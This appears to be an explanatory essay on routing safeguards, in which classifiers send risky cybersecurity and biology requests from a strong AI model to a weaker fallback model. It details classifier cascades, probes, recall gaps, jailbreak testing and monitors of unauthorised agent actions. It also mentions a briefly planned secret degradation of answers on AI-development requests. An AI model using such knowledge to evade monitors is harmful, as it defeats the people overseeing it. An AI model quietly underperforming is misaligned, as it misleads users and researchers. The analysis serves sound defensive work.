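# Whether routing-based safeguards can scale as AI models become more capable

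## What routing safeguards are and what it would mean for them to scale

A routing safeguard uses an automated classifier to determine whether a strong AI model or a weaker one answers a user's request. The user selects the strong model (the main model) and nearly always gets its answers. When the classifier flags a request as belonging to a risky category, such as writing software that breaks into computers, the weaker model (the fallback model) answers instead. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, introduced this arrangement for cybersecurity in February 2026. Four months later Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, relied on it to publicly release a model that it had until then considered too dangerous for general use.

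### Answering, refusing or handing over

A user might paste in a program and ask for a working attack on a flaw in it. The request reads the same whether it comes from an engineer testing her own company's product or from a criminal. The provider can let the main model answer and risk helping a criminal, refuse and risk turning away an engineer, or send the request to an older model that can discuss the flaw and suggest a repair but is much worse at building the attack.

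Handing requests over to another model is most attractive when a model is useful in almost every field and dangerous in a few. The clearest case is Claude Fable 5, which shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, a version for vetted organisations with some of the safeguards lifted. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the first model of this class, Claude Mythos Preview, only to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. But in Anthropic's early data on Fable 5, more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback. Withholding Fable 5 to stop a few users would have kept it from the people in those sessions too.

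Handing flagged requests to a fallback model, rather than refusing them, also makes false alarms less harmful. A student whose harmless chemistry question sets off the classifier gets a somewhat weaker answer instead of none. A provider can therefore tolerate far more false alarms than it could if every flag meant a refusal. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic explains that it deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, and that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Routing does not reduce the harm from dangerous requests that the classifier misses, because the main model still answers them at full strength.

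Routing relies on the weaker model being too weak to do the damage. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, Opus 4.8, the first fallback model for Fable 5, lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards too, and may refuse them. Providers also combine routing with outright refusal. For example, Anthropic refuses attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning without sending them to a second model, according to its help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

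Anthropic also briefly planned for Fable 5 to give worse answers, without telling the user, when a request seemed aimed at developing frontier language models. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, critics objected that the secrecy would keep academic researchers from measuring the model properly and would make any Anthropic release hard to trust. A day after the launch, the company switched to visibly handing such requests to Opus 4.8.

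### The basic terms

A classifier here is a smaller automated system that judges whether a request or an answer falls in a risky category. Anthropic's biology classifier, for example, has to distinguish questions about blood tests from questions about modifying viruses. Classifiers commonly produce a score, and the provider chooses the threshold above which a score counts as a flag. OpenAI set its first-stage classifier's threshold to catch at least 90% of cybersecurity-related content, according to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). A block occurs when a flag stops the main model's answer, whether a refusal or a fallback answer follows.

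A false positive is a harmless request that the classifier flags. In the week of Fable 5's launch, a writer for Understanding AI asked the model "What is protein?" and was downgraded to the weaker model. A false negative is a harmful request that the classifier lets through, such as a request for working attack code that gets a full answer from the main model.

Recall is the share of harmful requests that a classifier catches, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct. OpenAI tested its second-stage cybersecurity monitor on deliberately difficult user prompts and found a recall of 77.8% and a precision of 37.1%. The monitor therefore missed more than one in five harmful requests, and nearly two in three of its flags were false positives. The prompts included borderline cases and examples that an earlier version of the monitor had misclassified, so neither figure describes ordinary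 traffic. The results do reflect OpenAI's choice to accept more false positives in order to miss fewer harmful requests. Lowering the threshold for flagging a request has this effect, and a provider may do so deliberately to create a safety margin, a band of probably harmless requests that it flags so that it misses fewer harmful ones.

Dual use and uplift help explain why classification is hard. Knowledge or work is dual use when it serves both legitimate and harmful purposes. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug whose developers began by isolating the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Uplift is the help towards serious harm that a model gives beyond what a person could get from other sources. A textbook account of how vaccines work gives no uplift because it is available in any library, but expert troubleshooting of a dangerous experiment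 might give a great deal.

A jailbreak is an attempt to get around a safeguard, typically by wording a harmful request to look innocent. The more serious kind is the universal jailbreak, a single way of prompting that works across a range of harmful requests. When OpenAI paid testers to look for universal jailbreaks, it counted a submission as complete only if the same approach succeeded on all six of its sample requests.

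### From GPT-5.3-Codex to Claude Fable 5.2

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for long programming tasks, on 5 February 2026. It was the first launch that the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for tying safeguards to measured capability. The model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's cyber evaluations, and OpenAI could no longer rule out High capability, though it had no definitive evidence of it. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a page for developers, names GPT-5.2 as the model that receives rerouted traffic and predicts that rerouting will affect a very small portion of traffic. This first version was coarser than its successors, with checks that applied largely to whole accounts. Affected users could regain access to the main model by verifying their identity. OpenAI said it planned to move to checks on individual requests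 in most cases.

Anthropic followed with Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. The launch classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (collecting a model's answers on a large scale to train a competing model). Requests flagged in any of these areas went to Opus 4.8. Three days later, Anthropic suspended access to the model (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026), then later restored it.

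On 24 July Anthropic extended the arrangement to Claude Opus 5, a cheaper model than Fable 5. Opus 5 was weaker at cyberattacks than Fable 5, but it had improved enough on Opus 4.8 to get its own fallback for penetration testing, exploit generation and scanning compiled programs for flaws. Anthropic says in *Introducing Claude Opus 5* that it expects these classifiers to intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's. Much of that gap must come from a looser rule for a less dangerous model (Opus 5 may search source code for vulnerabilities, for instance), so the figure is weak evidence about whether classifiers were getting better at telling requests apart. The launch also redirected Fable 5's blocked biology requests to Opus 5, which gave those users better answers without any change to the classifier.

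On 7 August, Anthropic released a retrained biology classifier that cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its testing, this time on the same main model. Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September and Opus 5.5 later that month. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) describes Fable 5.1 as having adjusted safety interventions. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Anthropic's help pages, including *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, and its product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, give the later pairings of main and fallback models.

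| Release (2026) | Main model | Fallback for cybersecurity | Fallback for biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 February | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.2 | none announced |
| 9 June | Claude Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8; Opus 5 from 24 July |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | none |
| 1 September | Claude Fable 5.1 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 |
| September | Claude Opus 5.5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 |

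The November release is the most interesting for scaling because the main model improved while blocks fell. The unrestricted version's score on a test of rediscovering published software vulnerabilities rose from 78.3% to 89.6%. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* reports that Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks in early testing of the same release, including drops of about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology. The company says the safeguards are as robust as before. These results all come from Anthropic's own measurements.

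### Other kinds of routing

Sending requests to different models is older and much more common than routing for safety. To save money, many AI products use a router that estimates how hard a request is and picks the cheapest model likely to handle it. Goel's *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities* reports that Fable 5.2 can similarly act as an orchestrator that delegates simpler tasks to smaller models. A mistake in this kind of routing wastes some money or lowers the quality of the answer, and users have little reason to deceive the router. A safeguard classifier, by contrast, has to work against people who want it to fail, and the requests it diverts are often the hardest ones, for which the user most wants the strong model.

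Routing can also send requests to a more capable model. In September 2025 OpenAI began moving some sensitive ChatGPT conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, from the ordinary chat model to a slower reasoning model, on the premise that a more capable model would handle them with more care. In cybersecurity and biology, requests go to a weaker model instead because the capability itself is the hazard.

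### Five conditions for scaling

A routing safeguard has to do more as the main model improves. A better model is dangerous in more fields and can complete more of the work in each. Anthropic had long blocked only a narrow selection of bioweapons-related questions, but by June 2026 it was no longer certain that this was enough. Better models also work for longer without supervision, which gives a classifier more to read and more chances to miss a harmful step. If the safeguard becomes inadequate, the provider has to withhold the model, as Anthropic did in April, or accept the added risk.

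The safeguard scales if the following five things hold as the main model improves.

- (a) Misses stay rare. The test is recall on harmful requests, including kinds of request that earlier models could not have carried out. Holding recall constant may not be enough, since each miss releases more uplift when the model behind it is stronger.

- (b) Harmless requests are not increasingly diverted. The average across all users can hide a lot here. Fable 5 launched with fallbacks in under 5% of sessions, yet Anthropic still advised professional biologists against using it for research months later. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, notes that the rate at which safety classifiers triggered on FrontierBench, a benchmark of difficult technical work, fell from 42% to 5% with Opus 5.

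- (c) A fallback model exists that is both safe and useful. The obvious candidate is last season's model, but that model has been improving too. Opus 5 answers biology questions without a fallback. Its successor Opus 5.5 was capable enough in biology that Anthropic put a classifier in front of it and Opus 5 behind it.

- (d) Breaking the system stays slow and costly. Anthropic considers it likely impossible to prevent universal jailbreaks completely. Its stated aim is to make the remaining ones take so much time and money that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale. Hours of skilled work per successful break are therefore a better measure than whether a break exists.

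- (e) The screening stays affordable. Anthropic's classifiers check every request along with everything the model reads on the way, including files and web search results, so the bill grows with the length of the task as well as with the number of users. Understanding AI reports that a redesign in early 2026 made Anthropic's filtering dramatically cheaper while it also caught harmful prompts more reliably.

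A provider can satisfy almost any one of these conditions by giving up another. Blocking all biology requests satisfies (a) in that field but fails (b) completely, which is roughly what Fable 5 did on its first day. An older fallback model is safer but less useful. A larger classifier may catch more and resist attack better, but it costs more to run on every request. A single release therefore has to meet all the conditions at once. The 55% drop in blocks on Fable 5.2 is evidence for (b), but it is evidence of scaling only if recall did not also fall.

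## How a request is screened and handed to another model

A routing safeguard has to judge every request before the main model has written much of its answer. Having a second large model read all of that traffic would take a lot of compute, so developers screen in two stages. A classifier that uses very little compute checks every request, and a more compute-intensive one checks only the requests the first flags as suspicious. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed public description of such a system, which Anthropic built to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. That system refused the requests it blocked rather than routing them to another model. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it called the model's classifiers an extension of its earlier ones but gave few details of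 how they work, so the Sonnet 4.5 system is the best guide to how Anthropic screens a request.

### Two checks on one request

Suppose a user asks for help growing a virus in a laboratory. The main model splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at each layer, computes thousands of intermediate numbers, called activations, for each token. An activation probe multiplies these activations by weights fixed in training and adds the results into a single score for how likely the exchange is to be harmful.

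The main model has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds only the multiplication and the sum. Cunningham and colleagues give an example using Gemma 3, a family of openly available models. A probe on the 27-billion-parameter version needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running the 4-billion-parameter version as a separate classifier needs about 8 billion, or roughly 20,000 times as many. In earlier work, Anthropic researchers found that a probe performs about as well as a separate classifier with 2% of the main model's size, but they had not yet tested the probe against attackers who adapt to it.

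A single odd word can produce a high score, so the system uses a running average over recent tokens. If the average exceeds a threshold, the system sends the exchange to the second classifier, a language model that Anthropic fine-tuned (trained further for this one task) from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models. This classifier reads the text itself. The system then combines the two scores, weighting the probe's at 55% and the second classifier's at 45%.

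Keeping the probe's score in the final decision helps because the two classifiers make different mistakes. On about 7,000 attempted attacks, the probe and the Haiku classifier agreed with each other less than two text-reading classifiers did, and together they let fewer attacks through than either did alone. The researchers chose the weights for this comparison on the same data they tested on, which probably makes the combination look slightly better than it is. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific questions than the text-reading classifiers did, so a provider that let the probe block answers by itself would turn away more scientists.

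Both checks continue while the main model writes, because a question about a virus may be too vague to flag and the answer may still contain a dangerous protocol. Some answers also look harmless unless they are read alongside the request. Anthropic's 2025 system used one classifier for requests and another that evaluated answers without the request. The newer design uses an exchange classifier, which evaluates both together. In Anthropic's tests, this change roughly halved the rate at which human attackers found serious gaps.

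Checking an answer as it is being written lets the user start reading immediately, but the system cannot take back words it has already shown, so it has to stop quickly after a flag. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a test in which an implementation error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. One participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak until Anthropic traced the result to this error.

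### After a block

When the classifiers block a request in the Claude apps, the app normally reruns it automatically on the fallback model in the same conversation, shows a notice and labels the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. The conversation stays on the fallback model until the user switches back. Because the classifiers check the whole conversation, the original request can trigger another block after the switch, so Anthropic suggests editing it first. If users turn off automatic switching, a block pauses the conversation until they choose to reword the request or send it to the weaker fallback model.

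Developers who build products on Claude use the API, an interface through which programs send requests. There, a blocked request is not passed to another model by default. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the developer receives a normal response, not an error, with a code that marks it as a refusal and usually a category such as cybersecurity or biology. The main model can also decline a request because of its own training, which produces the same code. When a classifier blocks a request, customers can tell from the category which classifier it was.

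The developer can ask Anthropic's servers to retry a blocked request on the model Anthropic recommends for its category, name up to three fallback models to try in order, or write the retry into their own software. Some categories have no recommended fallback, so the refusal stands for those requests.

This setup leaves room for mistakes. Monitoring software that looks for errors will not detect refusals. An agent (a model that carries out a task in many steps) may start helper agents, and each helper's requests need their own fallback setting. If the fallback model is overloaded, the user gets the refusal. These problems all leave the user without an answer, but none of them releases the main model's answer to a flagged request.

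The system can also block an answer partway through. If the user is already seeing the text appear, the fallback model continues from the main model's partial text. If the application was waiting for the complete answer, the system discards the partial text and the fallback model starts over.

After a fallback, the API keeps a record for about an hour and sends later requests in the same conversation directly to the fallback model, provided the developer has fallbacks turned on. Anthropic calls this sticky routing. It saves customers from paying for attempts that the classifier would probably block again. It also makes false positives more disruptive, because one mistaken flag early in a long conversation can move much of the remaining work to the weaker model. The fallback model therefore answers a larger share of requests than the classifier blocks.

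At first, Anthropic charged nothing for a request that a classifier blocked before the model produced any output. It now charges for such blocks in biology, frontier model development and attempts to extract the model's reasoning, but not in cybersecurity. The company wants to make it expensive to test the safeguards repeatedly. It says it charges only in categories where it measures few false positives, which implies that they are more common in cybersecurity. When a classifier stops an answer partway through, the customer pays for the input and the text written so far, whatever the category.

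The fallback answer is a separate charge at the weaker model's rate. Switching would also add the cost of a new prompt cache, the processed copy of a long conversation that providers store so that the model does not have to process it again at every turn. Anthropic's *Fallback credit* explains that each model needs its own cache, so a switch means writing the whole conversation into a new one. Anthropic refunds this extra cost on most models.

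### Training the classifiers

A classifier needs many examples of harmful and harmless exchanges, and Anthropic uses language models to write most of them. The process starts with a constitution, a plain-language list of the kinds of content to allow and to block. Sharma and colleagues give an example for chemical weapons that lists explaining high-school chemistry as allowed and purifying restricted chemicals as blocked.

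A model without safety training, which will answer almost anything, then writes requests that cover every category on the list, followed by harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model filters out any refusals. Next, the developers have models translate and paraphrase the examples so that the classifier does not depend on particular wordings. They also use automated red-teaming, in which a model generates new attacks for the training data from descriptions of known attack techniques. Finally, they add harmless exchanges that Anthropic collected from contractors, not from its users' conversations.

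This method lets developers extend a safeguard fairly quickly when a better model becomes dangerous in a new field, because they can rewrite the constitution and generate new examples without waiting for real misuse. They can also use it to reduce false positives, as Sharma and colleagues did partly by adding many more kinds of harmless content to the constitution. The obvious weakness is that a classifier may never see an example of a harm that the constitution leaves out.

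A further difficulty comes from checking answers as they appear. Each training example has one label for the whole exchange, but the probe has to produce a score after every token. Consider two exchanges that open with the same harmless paragraph, after which one turns to weapons. Ordinary training would push the probe's estimate towards 50% during the shared opening, since half of the exchanges that begin this way are harmful. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by multiplying the error at each token *t* by the weight

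w_t = exp(z_t / τ) / Σ_s exp(z_s / τ)

Here z_t is the probe's averaged score at that token, the sum runs over all the tokens in the exchange, and τ sets how strongly the weighting favours high scores. Tokens with low scores have almost no weight, so the probe can give the opening a low score without penalty. A confident false alarm carries a heavy penalty, which is appropriate because a single alarm ends the answer. In the researchers' tests, probes trained without the weighting or the averaging let the most attacks through.

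### OpenAI's version

OpenAI already used two-stage screening in 2025, before it began routing cybersecurity requests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers three models released in July, the flagship Sol and the cheaper Terra and Luna. On all three, a fast classifier checks whether a conversation touches on cybersecurity or on biological and chemical risk. A slower reasoning model then reviews what the classifier passes on, identifies the type of threat, if any, and blocks high-risk answers.

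The July release added activation classifiers to Sol and Terra. These monitor the main model's activations for patterns that suggest it is about to produce harmful content. When they find one, the system stops showing the answer so that the user can't keep reading it during a separate check, then either blocks the answer or lets it continue. This slows the system somewhat. Activation patterns differ between models, so OpenAI has to train and tune the classifiers separately for each one.

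Cunningham and colleagues point out that the first stage of OpenAI's earlier systems filtered by topic, whereas Anthropic's first stage looks for attempted jailbreaks. A topic filter is probably harder to evade, but it sends nearly everything that a working biologist or security engineer asks to the second stage, which then uses more compute on those users' requests.

On a deliberately difficult test set, OpenAI's full system had a recall of 94.8% in biology and 80.6% in cybersecurity. OpenAI published no precision figures with these results, so they don't show how many harmless requests the system blocked. It said that Sol's safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful cyber activity as those on previous models, and acknowledged that this would get in the way of some harmless users.

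On cybersecurity, the system caught 74.9% of harmful cases from the prompt and 79.8% from the model's output, but only 80.6% overall. If the overall figure counts cases flagged by either check, two checks that made unrelated mistakes would have caught about 95%. The checks seem to miss largely the same cases, so a second check of the same conversation adds very little.

GPT-6 Astra followed in September. It is the first model that OpenAI rates as "Critical" in cybersecurity, the level above High. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes three layers against cyber misuse: the model's own refusals, the classifiers, and a later review of activity for patterns of abuse. OpenAI put much of its new effort into the model's refusals. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol. The classifiers therefore have fewer requests to catch, since they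 need to catch only those the model does not refuse.

OpenAI also applies a stricter rule to accounts it considers higher risk, and its monitoring of those users uses more context. A separate monitor checks whether Astra itself is taking unauthorised actions. If this monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the user may have to review the action before the task continues. On the API, the task stops.

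OpenAI relies less than Anthropic on handing requests to a weaker model. After a block on GPT-5.6, ChatGPT and Codex users can choose to retry the request on a less capable model. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, API customers can temporarily lose access to the main model if suspicious activity passes a certain threshold. The suspension can affect a whole organisation if its software does not tell OpenAI which end user sent each request. OpenAI also blocks individual requests from customers whose data it does not retain. A suspension disrupts a legitimate user's work much more than an answer from a weaker model does, so OpenAI can tolerate fewer false positives on the API than Anthropic can in its apps.

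### What the screening has cost so far

Sharma and colleagues found that classifiers caught more attacks at the same false-positive rate when they were larger or trained on more data. A provider can therefore improve its safeguard, up to a point, by spending more to train and run it.

Anthropic's first prototype, which it gave to human testers in the 2025 study, was too strict to use in a product. It refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai because the developers had set it to miss as little as possible. An improved version with smaller classifiers raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations. It added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the main model.

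Cunningham and colleagues then built three successors and compared them with their own version of the 2025 design.

| System | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, with separate classifiers for requests and answers | 100 | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier on all traffic | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
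| Activation probe, then the larger classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The 3.5 in the last row is a percentage of the computing the old system used, not of the main model's computing. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that running the new system on Claude Opus 4.0 traffic would add roughly 1% to the main model's computing. The two figures are consistent, since the old system added 23.7%, and 3.5% of that is about 0.8%.

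Refusals fell less than costs did. Anthropic's summary reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% in the 2025 study to 0.05%, but the two figures come from different traffic and from classifiers with different constitutions. In the table, which is closer to a like-for-like comparison, refusals fell by about a third, and the final system refused slightly more often than the two before it.

All of these rates also describe a safeguard against a narrow set of weapons-related requests. Fable 5's classifiers cover a much wider range of requests, so the 0.05% figure is a poor guide to how often a broad routing safeguard would interrupt people. The compute figures apply better to a broad safeguard, because the probe and the second classifier use the same amount of compute per token whatever they are meant to detect.

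### The arithmetic of a two-stage cascade

The cost of a two-stage cascade is easy to work out. Let c1 be the cost of the first stage and c2 the cost of the second, both as a share of what the main model costs to run, and let r be the share of traffic that the first stage passes on. The average cost per request is then

c1 + r × c2

If the first stage uses 0.1% as much compute as the main model, the second uses 20%, and the first passes on 5% of the traffic, then screening uses 0.1% + 5% × 20% = 1.1% as much compute as the main model. Running the second stage on all traffic would use 20%, about 18 times as much.

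Anthropic's measurements fit the formula well. In the third system in the table, the first stage was about a third of the size of the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. The formula gives total compute of 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times that of the larger classifier, with the first stage using 77% of the total, the same share that Cunningham and colleagues report. The final system replaced that first stage with a probe that uses almost no compute and passed on 5.5% of traffic, so the formula gives 0.055. This is about an eighth of 0.43, and the researchers measured a roughly eightfold reduction.

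The system blocks a harmful request only if both stages flag it, so overall recall is the first stage's recall multiplied by the second stage's recall on the requests that reach it. With recalls of 98% and 97%, overall recall is about 95%. Of 1,000 harmful requests, the first stage misses 20, the second misses 29 of the remaining 980, and the system blocks 951.

The second stage never receives the 20 that the first stage missed, so the first stage has to be very sensitive, even if this means many false alarms. These matter little because the second stage clears most of them. In Anthropic's final system, the probe passed 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, which cleared about 99% of it, and the system refused 0.05% of all traffic.

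A provider can lower the first stage's threshold to catch more harmful requests. If the first stage then passes on 10% of requests instead of 5%, the overhead in the example rises from 1.1% to 2.1%. But even if the first stage missed nothing, overall recall could not exceed 97% without a better second classifier.

### Whether cost is a barrier

For ordinary traffic, cost is not a barrier to scaling, because the formula gives a low figure even under quite pessimistic assumptions. If only a classifier as large and expensive as the main model could judge its output, running that classifier on 5% of traffic would add about 5% to the cost. If the classifier instead stays the same size while the main model grows, screening becomes a smaller share of the total cost. Covering additional dangerous fields would also be affordable. Five separate cascades like the one in the example would add 5.5%, and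 they might add less if they shared a second stage.

The result depends heavily on r. The first stage might pass on almost every request from a security company or a biology laboratory, and the overhead in the example would then approach 20%. That is close to the overhead of the 2025 system, which Cunningham and colleagues say limited its use in real products. A provider could charge such customers more or give them verified access with a different set of checks. Small models have a similar problem because the same classifier adds proportionally more overhead to them.

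Some of the costs come with each new model rather than each request. Providers have to retrain probes for every main model, and testing is also expensive. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. A large provider can spread these costs over an enormous number of requests, but a small one may find them harder to afford, particularly if it releases new models often.

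Cheap screening is not necessarily accurate. Anthropic cut the cost of its classifiers by a factor of almost 30 in a year, while OpenAI's cybersecurity system still missed nearly one in five harmful cases on its hardest tests. Developers could afford to spend several times as much on screening as Anthropic's figures imply, but the extra spending will help only if it produces a second classifier that recognises the cases current ones miss.

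## Where the line between allowed and routed requests is drawn

A safeguard classifier enforces a policy that people wrote. Before a developer can label training examples, someone has to decide whether scanning a stranger's server or growing a virus for a vaccine counts as harmful. Anthropic changed its answers several times between June and November 2026, as its models became more capable and its first rules interrupted a lot of harmless work.

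### Four categories of cybersecurity work

Fable 5 returned to general use at the start of July with a new cybersecurity classifier. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the classifier stops over 99% of attempts at the jailbreak that had led the US government to impose export controls. Anthropic also published the policy behind its cyber classifiers, which sorts requests into four categories.

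| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware; sabotaging a power or water system; moving stolen data off a victim's machines | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing; developing exploits; finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known good actors |
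| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly reachable systems; finding flaws that other tools can already find; testing encryption protocols for research | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Secure coding; analysing logs; taking malware apart to see how it works | Allow; any block is probably a false positive |

The ranking reflects how much each activity helps attackers compared with defenders. Defenders regularly practise evading antivirus software, for instance, but Anthropic prohibits it because it is common in real attacks and can do a lot of harm.

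High-risk dual use covers much of the ordinary work of security professionals. A penetration tester, whom a company hires to break into its systems and report the weaknesses, takes the same steps as a criminal: getting in, gaining more privileges and moving to other machines. Anthropic says the difference is who does the work and under what authorisation. A classifier that reads only the conversation can't check either, since anyone can type that they have permission. The main model's judgement doesn't solve this. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the model accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did.

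Work on software flaws falls into three of the four categories. Repairing a known flaw is benign, finding one that other tools can find is low-risk, and finding one they would miss is high-risk. A user who asks the model to check a program for bugs could be making any of these requests.

The policy also excludes fraud, cheating in games and getting around captchas from the scope of the cyber classifiers, though Anthropic has separate classifiers for some of them.

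### The safety margin

Classifiers make the most mistakes on requests close to the line. Anthropic therefore sets the threshold so that they also flag much of the low-risk category and some benign requests. This leaves a wide margin, so a request has to look very clearly safe to reach the main model. Anthropic can adjust the margin, and made it wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

A provider chooses separately what it wants to block (the policy) and how much else it will block to be sure of catching it (the margin). Blocks can therefore fall because the provider has loosened the policy, narrowed the margin and accepted more misses, or trained a classifier that makes fewer mistakes. Only the last of these reduces blocks without letting more risky requests through, and the number of blocks alone doesn't show which one happened.

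With Fable 5.1, Anthropic began letting every user search source code for vulnerabilities, but chose a wider margin because the model had become better at cyberattacks. The system card reports that Fable 5.1 produced fewer false positives than Fable 5 did at launch despite the wider margin, though its classifiers were still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's. The drop in false positives may reflect a better classifier, but some of it may come from allowing vulnerability searches.

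Anthropic had to judge how far to widen the margin. It placed the unrestricted model in the lower of its two tiers of cyber risk, where models still depend on people to complete large operations, but said the model was getting closer to the upper tier. It reached the same conclusion about the next release. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi asks what test results would have changed Anthropic's mind. Without an answer, outsiders can't predict how much more cybersecurity work Anthropic would put behind the classifier for a better model.

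The margin lowers performance on work unrelated to security. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same underlying model, so a large gap between their scores probably comes from the safeguards. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports a gap of 5.1 points on Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work. Anthropic attributes the gap to cyber safeguards in a footnote, although the tasks don't involve cybersecurity. Command-line work probably resembles hacking to a classifier because both involve passwords, network connections and control of other machines.

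TecnoAndroid's *Claude Mythos 5.2 scova più bug* reports that under Fable 5.1, a simple request to log in to a cloud server could go to Opus 4.8 as high-risk, even though Fable had set up the cloud account itself. Anthropic lists cloud administration as benign, so routing the request was a mistake under its own policy.

### A rule that depends on other models

Unlike the other items in the high-risk category, vulnerabilities "not easily found by other widely available models" can't be identified without knowing what those models can do. Anthropic reasons that defenders gain more than attackers from learning about most flaws, because defenders can fix them. If many models can find a flaw, blocking Fable only slows the repair. But revealing a flaw that only Fable and a few top experts can find would give attackers something new.

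Anthropic states this rule in words, but it amounts roughly to a comparison. Let M(x) be the main model's chance of completing a task x, and let B_t(x) be the best chance that someone would have with other widely available models at time t. The rule blocks the task when

M(x) − B_t(x) > k

where k is the amount of uplift that the provider will tolerate. Suppose the main model finds a certain kind of flaw 60% of the time and the best alternatives find it 10% of the time. The gap is 50 percentage points, so the request is high-risk. If the alternatives reach 55% six months later, the gap is only 5 points and the same request becomes low-risk, although neither the request nor the main model has changed.

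In its draft scale for grading jailbreaks, Anthropic illustrates the effect with Log4Shell, a severe flaw, made public in December 2021, in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell before anyone else could would have been serious. The same jailbreak today would score zero for capability gain, because every scanner detects the flaw.

This partly helps with scaling, because the amount of work the rule blocks depends on the main model's lead over its competitors, not on its absolute capability. If all the leading developers improve at the same pace, the blocked tasks become harder but not necessarily more numerous. But less cautious developers can loosen the rule for everyone, because a capability stops counting as uplift once their models offer it. Anthropic's explanation refers to "many" models being able to find a flaw, which gives some protection against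 a single careless release.

A relative rule also makes training data go out of date. Anthropic trains its cyber classifiers on exchanges that break the policy, and an exchange that broke it in July might be acceptable by December. If nobody corrects the label, the classifier will keep blocking help that attackers can get elsewhere. A new main model may also find kinds of flaws that nobody thought to label, so the classifier may fail to block help with them. To keep the labels right, the provider has to keep testing its competitors' models as well as its own.

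Applying the rule to a live request is even harder, because a request to check a file for security problems reads the same whether the file contains an obvious mistake or one that experts have missed for years. Once the main model has found a flaw, the classifier can look at the answer, but it then has to judge whether other models would have found the flaw too. According to Help Net Security, an unnamed security firm found that every other frontier model it tested had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos 5.2 discovered. The firm had to run the other models to learn this, which a classifier can't do in the middle of a conversation.

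Anthropic seems to have moved towards a rule that is easier to apply. Fable 5.1 allows searches of source code at every access level, and TecnoAndroid reports that Fable 5.2 still blocks some vulnerability research on binaries, the compiled form in which companies usually distribute programs. A classifier can easily detect whether a user has supplied source code or a binary, and that distinction doesn't change when a competitor releases a better model. It also partly separates defenders from attackers, since a company has the source code of its own software and an outsider often doesn't. This doesn't help with open-source software, because anyone can read the code.

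The simpler rule provides less protection than the July policy was meant to. A user searching source code may now find the kind of subtle flaw that Anthropic had wanted to withhold. Fable still blocks requests to turn a flaw into a working attack, so protection now depends more on that block.

### Biology, where Anthropic started with a topic rule

A provider can avoid the problem of expiring labels by blocking a whole topic. A question about viruses is a biology question whatever other models can do, so its label stays correct. But a topic rule also catches a vast number of harmless requests, as happened when Anthropic deliberately blocked almost all biology queries at Fable 5's launch.

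An informal outside test shows how broad the rule was. In *fable5 classifier fpr*, seconds0 tested Fable 5 on 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard collection of exam questions. The safeguard blocked 43 of them, while Opus 4.8 answered all 120. The blocked questions included all 15 in high-school biology and 11 of the 15 in virology, but none in mathematics, philosophy or econometrics. With so few questions, the difference between high-school biology and virology could be chance, but the contrast between biology and the unrelated subjects is much too large for that. Such a contrast would be expected from a rule that blocks requests by topic.

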